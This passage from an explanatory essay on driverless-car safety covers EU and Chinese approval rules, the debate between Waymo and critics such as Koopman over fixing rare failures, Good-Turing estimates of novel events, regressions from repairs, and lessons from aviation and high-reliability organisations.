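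The European Union requires fully automated vehicles to be approved in advance. Its 2022 regulation calls for tests, an audit of the maker's safety management, and reports once the vehicles are in service. The system must cope with all "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations in its operational design domain and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it can't continue. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million kilometres at an average of 30 kilometres per hour. Approval therefore has to rest mainly on the maker's tests and arguments. For events that were not reasonably foreseeable, the regulation relies mostly on the duty to stop safely and report what happened.

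China lets selected manufacturers put automated cars on specified public roads through a pilot programme that four ministries set up in 2023. A car must recognise when it is leaving its approved conditions and reduce the risk if nobody takes over. The first two models approved, in December 2025, could drive themselves only on certain roads, one at up to 50 kilometres per hour and the other at up to 80. Since early 2025, manufacturers have also needed the industry ministry's approval before releasing updates that affect this kind of automated driving. Officials can then check whether the old safety evidence still applies, although a paper review could easily have missed a fault like Waymo's with school buses.

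## Does fixing each failure make the next surprise less likely?

A company can send one repair to its whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Developers therefore expect surprises to become rarer as their machines gain experience. Critics reply that there are so many kinds of rare event that fixing the failures seen so far leaves much of the danger in place.

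### The flywheel and the heavy tail

Waymo (2023) told customers that each software update brings improvements "across our entire fleet". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how these updates are made. An AI model called the Critic searches driving logs for poor driving. Waymo generates a better response to each event and trains the driving software on it. The Critic then checks in simulation whether the new version fixes the problem, and Waymo releases it if a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

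Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this a "data flywheel" that can "systematically address the long tail of driving scenarios". Waymo concedes that nobody can find every rare event on the road. It uses simulation to find some of them in advance, and a vision-language model to help with scenes far outside the usual training data. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lanes are clear, the model can prompt the car to take another route.

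Philip Koopman doubts that fixing each failure can catch up with new ones. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that there are "for practical purposes, an infinite number of edge cases", many of them new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. But if a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

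Koopman also objects that retraining on a failure may not cure it. Koopman distrusts end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, because it may make unwanted behavior hard to remove. This is speculation, and Waymo rejects a purely end-to-end design and checks every planned path with a separate layer. Koopman thinks companies may one day catch enough rare events for people to accept the remaining risk, but that this is "easily a decade away", if possible at all.

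Missy Cummings made a similar criticism around 2020 in *The Surprising Brittleness of AI*. When a vision system misses a sign behind a branch, engineers usually want more pictures of signs behind branches. She called this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and asked how much of it was practical or even possible. She also warned that demanding perfection could hold back useful machines.

Neither side expects to catch everything, but they disagree about how much danger lies in kinds of event that nobody has met. Koopman (2018) showed why this matters with an example of two fleets that each have one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

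After a billion miles, both fleets have had about 1,000 surprises. The first fleet has met every kind of surprise about ten times, so its engineers can fix nearly all of them. The second fleet has met only 1% of its kinds, and fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The example assumes that each repair covers only one kind of event. Waymo's best reply is probably that a model with general knowledge can apply one lesson to many situations. Suppose the second fleet's 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and one repair fixes a whole group. Each group then produces a surprise about once per billion miles. After a billion miles, the groups the fleet has not yet met account for e^(−1), or 37%, of the original danger, and after two billion for 14%. If each repair fixed only one kind, the figures would be 99% and 98%. The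 dispute therefore depends as much on how widely repairs generalise as on how many rare events there are.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A fleet's total number of surprises can't show which of Koopman's two examples it resembles, but the number of kinds that have occurred only once can. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If N is the number of events so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

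P(the next event is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

If a company has recorded 1,000 incidents, and 120 kinds of incident appear only once, the chance that the next one will be a new kind is about 120 / 1,000, or 12%.

This works because each incident can be compared with the other 999. Its kind is missing from them only if that incident was the sole example, which is true of 120 of the 1,000 incidents. So 12% of the incidents would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The estimate is fairly precise even with 1,000 incidents. If another 60 kinds appear exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%.

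The same 12% chance of a new kind can fall at very different rates as experience grows. The table shows how it changes as experience doubles, for three invented tails. In the thin tail, all kinds are equally common. In the other two, the chance falls in proportion to N^(−0.5) and N^(−0.1).

| Incidents so far | Thin tail | Heavy tail | Very heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
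| 2,000 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 11.2% |
| 4,000 | 0.02% | 6.0% | 10.4% |
| 8,000 | almost 0 | 4.2% | 9.7% |

With the very heavy tail, cutting the chance from 12% to 6% would take about 1,000 times as many incidents. A company could find out which column applies to it by recalculating the estimate each time its experience doubles.

If every repair worked perfectly, the failure rate would fall to 12% of its original level after the first 1,000 incidents. If one repair in five failed, and those repairs were for kinds of failure as common as the rest, the rate would be 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.88, or about 30%. More than half of the remaining failures would then be of kinds the company already knew about. Waymo's recent trouble looks more like failed repairs than a heavy tail. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman counted three temporary remedies by June 2026, for floods, school buses and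 freeway works, each followed by more incidents and a recall. At the end of November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a lasting remedy for closed freeway lanes.

The estimate has to count every encounter with a situation, whether or not the system fails. If it counted only failures, and engineers fixed every fault after its first appearance, no kind of failure would occur twice, and the formula would return 100% even for a fleet that was improving quickly. A car that handles a flooded road well should therefore still add one to the count for floods.

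The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as one kind of event. Waymo's two recall filings on freeway construction list at least 24 events. The estimate is 0% if they all count as one kind, "closed lanes", because none of them is then unique, and 100% if every arrangement of cones and signs counts as its own kind. It is most useful to group events that the same repair would fix, but engineers often learn only later which events those are. The remedy that Waymo promised in its June recall was meant to keep cars out of construction zones, but cars drove into closed lanes again in October.

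The estimate also does not measure harm, so the 12% of incidents that are new could include most of the deaths. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A record of a million tickets would probably include no million-dollar prize, even though such prizes exist.

The formula also assumes that the next event comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when a fleet enters a new city or its first winter. Growth can also hide progress. If a fleet drives ten times as far and has half as many surprises per mile, the public will hear of five times as many in total.

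### What public data could show

Outsiders have some of the data needed for such an estimate. Federal crash reports contain short descriptions, which a language model could sort by type, much as Jang sorted crashes by severity. Recall reports sometimes list earlier events with their dates.

But the crash reports omit near misses, and recall reports describe only problems that a company has decided to call defects. Neither source records how often cars handled the same situation successfully. IIHS considers the federal system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

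In *Written Testimony*, Mauricio Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, asked the US Senate for a national repository of safety data that would include crashes and miles driven. Waymo therefore supports more disclosure than the law now requires. Mileage data would help outsiders calculate crash rates for every company, but it would not show how many kinds of event a fleet had seen only once. A company could publish n₁ and N each quarter, along with its rules for sorting events, without releasing video or trade secrets.

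### How repairs create new faults

Engineers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. Waymo's school-bus fault was a regression caused by an update, and deleting the merging rules for glitch tokens broke more tokens than it fixed.

Suppose a system has 100 faults and one repair in five introduces a new one. Engineers then have to make 100 + 20 + 4 + ... = 125 repairs. But if each repair introduced one new fault on average, the work would never end. Repairs to learned systems are especially likely to introduce faults, because retraining adjusts numbers that many behaviours share. A network that learns to stop for hand-held signs may change how it responds to fixed ones.

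Waymo tries to catch regressions before release. According to Peña, a board of three senior executives uses twelve kinds of evaluation to decide whether each update goes out. The simulated part of this process may have a blind spot, because Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model represents some object badly, the car may mishandle it, the simulator may draw it wrongly and the Critic may then approve the result. Waymo mentions the danger of a driver "grading its own homework" and presents the Critic as the safeguard, but a Critic built from the same model is not fully independent. Reports from riders and residents help because they don't depend on the model.

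Some repairs also move a risk from one place to another. In the earlier example, a car had to choose between braking hard in front of a lorry and driving through a gap in some cones. Raising the penalty for entering construction zones made the car brake even when there was only a 30% chance that the zone was real, so in 70% of such cases it would brake in front of the lorry unnecessarily.

Jean Carlson and John Doyle gave a general account of this in 2002, in a theory they call highly optimised tolerance. In their best-known illustration, a planner cuts firebreaks through a model forest to lose as few trees as possible. If most sparks land in one corner, the best plan puts many firebreaks there and leaves large unbroken blocks elsewhere. Average losses are low, but a spark in a large block burns a huge area, and the plan may fail badly if the pattern of sparks changes.

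Dietterich applies their phrase "robust yet fragile" to engineered systems in general. Minimising cost or weight leaves a design close to the limit of what works under the conditions its designers planned for, so a small change in those conditions can cause a new kind of failure. Safety rules can encourage this pattern. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that current standards emphasise reducing the risk from hazards that engineers have specifically identified. A company that repairs only what has already gone wrong similarly concentrates its protection on known failures.

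A fault introduced by a software update reaches the whole fleet, just as a repair does, so the cars don't fail independently of one another the way human drivers do. In an interview with the journalist Junko Yoshida, Koopman considered a power cut in which 98% of cars do the right thing. In a fleet of 1,000, the other 20 would be in trouble at the same time (Yoshida, *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*).

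### Organisations that expect surprises

Engineers who can't predict the next failure can still organise themselves to notice it early. In the 1980s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began studying teams that do dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic controllers, nuclear plant operators and the crews of aircraft carriers. Later researchers summarised what these high-reliability organisations have in common. Their members assume that the system has faults nobody has seen yet, and treat anomalies and near misses as signs of those faults. They distrust simple explanations, keep track of what is happening from moment to moment, and practise improvising. In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank.

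In the undated slides on these organisations, Dietterich graded how well AI could do four of these jobs, alone or in a team with people.

| Job | AI alone | AI with people |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
| Improvising a solution | F | D |

The team scores lower on the first job because of poor displays and poor communication between people and machines. The grades don't account for today's language models, which are much better at proposing explanations and workarounds, so the two lower rows are probably out of date. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI without ensuring that "the human organization is highly reliable", and that still applies.

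The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents*, written in 1984 after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that accidents are inevitable in extremely complex systems, and that extra safety devices can add to the complexity. In a small example of this, debugging tools meant to help engineers understand errors slowed Cloudflare's network during the 2025 outage.

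The evidence for high-reliability organisations is also less direct than it looks, because the researchers chose teams that already had good records. Their studies can't show how many teams with the same habits had bad records.

### The pedestrian who jumped clear

Near misses are valuable because they are far more common than accidents, but software can easily overlook them. Dietterich gives the example of a car that has to keep at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of its way, so the car measures a gap of more than 2 metres and records no problem.

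Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss, because the danger appears only if someone asks what would have happened otherwise. Let s_t be the situation at time t and U(s_t) a score for how good it is. Now change something slightly a few moments earlier, such as the pedestrian's reaction, and work out the situation s′_t that would have followed. The event was a near miss if

U(s′_t) ≪ U(s_t)

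If the pedestrian jumped back 1.5 metres and the car passed at 2.2, the gap without the jump would have been 0.7.

If one pedestrian in 50 would fail to notice the car in time, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that ten such encounters pass without a collision. After those ten encounters, a company that counts collisions would probably have no warning, while one that counts counterfactual near misses would have ten warnings. Koopman similarly argues that dangerous events won't keep ending well by luck as their number grows.

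The hard part is deciding which changes to consider. Almost any drive would end in disaster if the imagined pedestrian behaved strangely enough, so the method needs a realistic model of how people behave, including when they fail to react. Dietterich describes near-miss detection as under-studied. A simulator like Waymo's, in which other road users respond to the car, seems well suited to testing such changes, since engineers could replay the encounter with a pedestrian who is looking at a phone. Waymo doesn't mention such replays in either of its two accounts of its learning cycle.

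### Does sharing near misses reduce accidents?

Aviation has the longest experience of fixing failures as they occur. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. In 1976, NASA started a confidential system that let crews and controllers report such events without giving their names to the regulator.

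The TWA case is good evidence that sharing one near miss could have prevented one accident. The effect of sharing in general is harder to measure. In the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators formed a joint team to study accidents and agree on remedies. They reported that the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83% within about ten years. Aircraft and warning equipment also improved over that period, partly because of the team's work, so nobody can credit the whole fall to shared information.

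Hospitals have tested the surgical checklist, a practice that spread with the same ideas. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once staff used a checklist. When Ontario later made checklists compulsory, a study of 101 hospitals found that the rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance. One likely explanation is that a checklist changes little unless staff believe in the habit of checking.

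The record for driverless cars is discouraging so far. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. Even with the district's information, Waymo couldn't reliably fix the problem.

Koopman wants companies to act the first time they see a problem, as the best airlines do. Waymo's filing for the spring freeway incidents lists one event on 11 April 2026 and twelve more over the next five weeks. If the company had kept its cars off freeways from the first event until it had a remedy that worked, it would have prevented the other twelve. Doing this for every oddity in millions of miles a week would stop the service, so a company needs to pick out the events that matter, probably by how bad the outcome could plausibly have been. By that standard, one car driving at speed past closure signs towards a road crew was enough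 to justify taking the cars off freeways.
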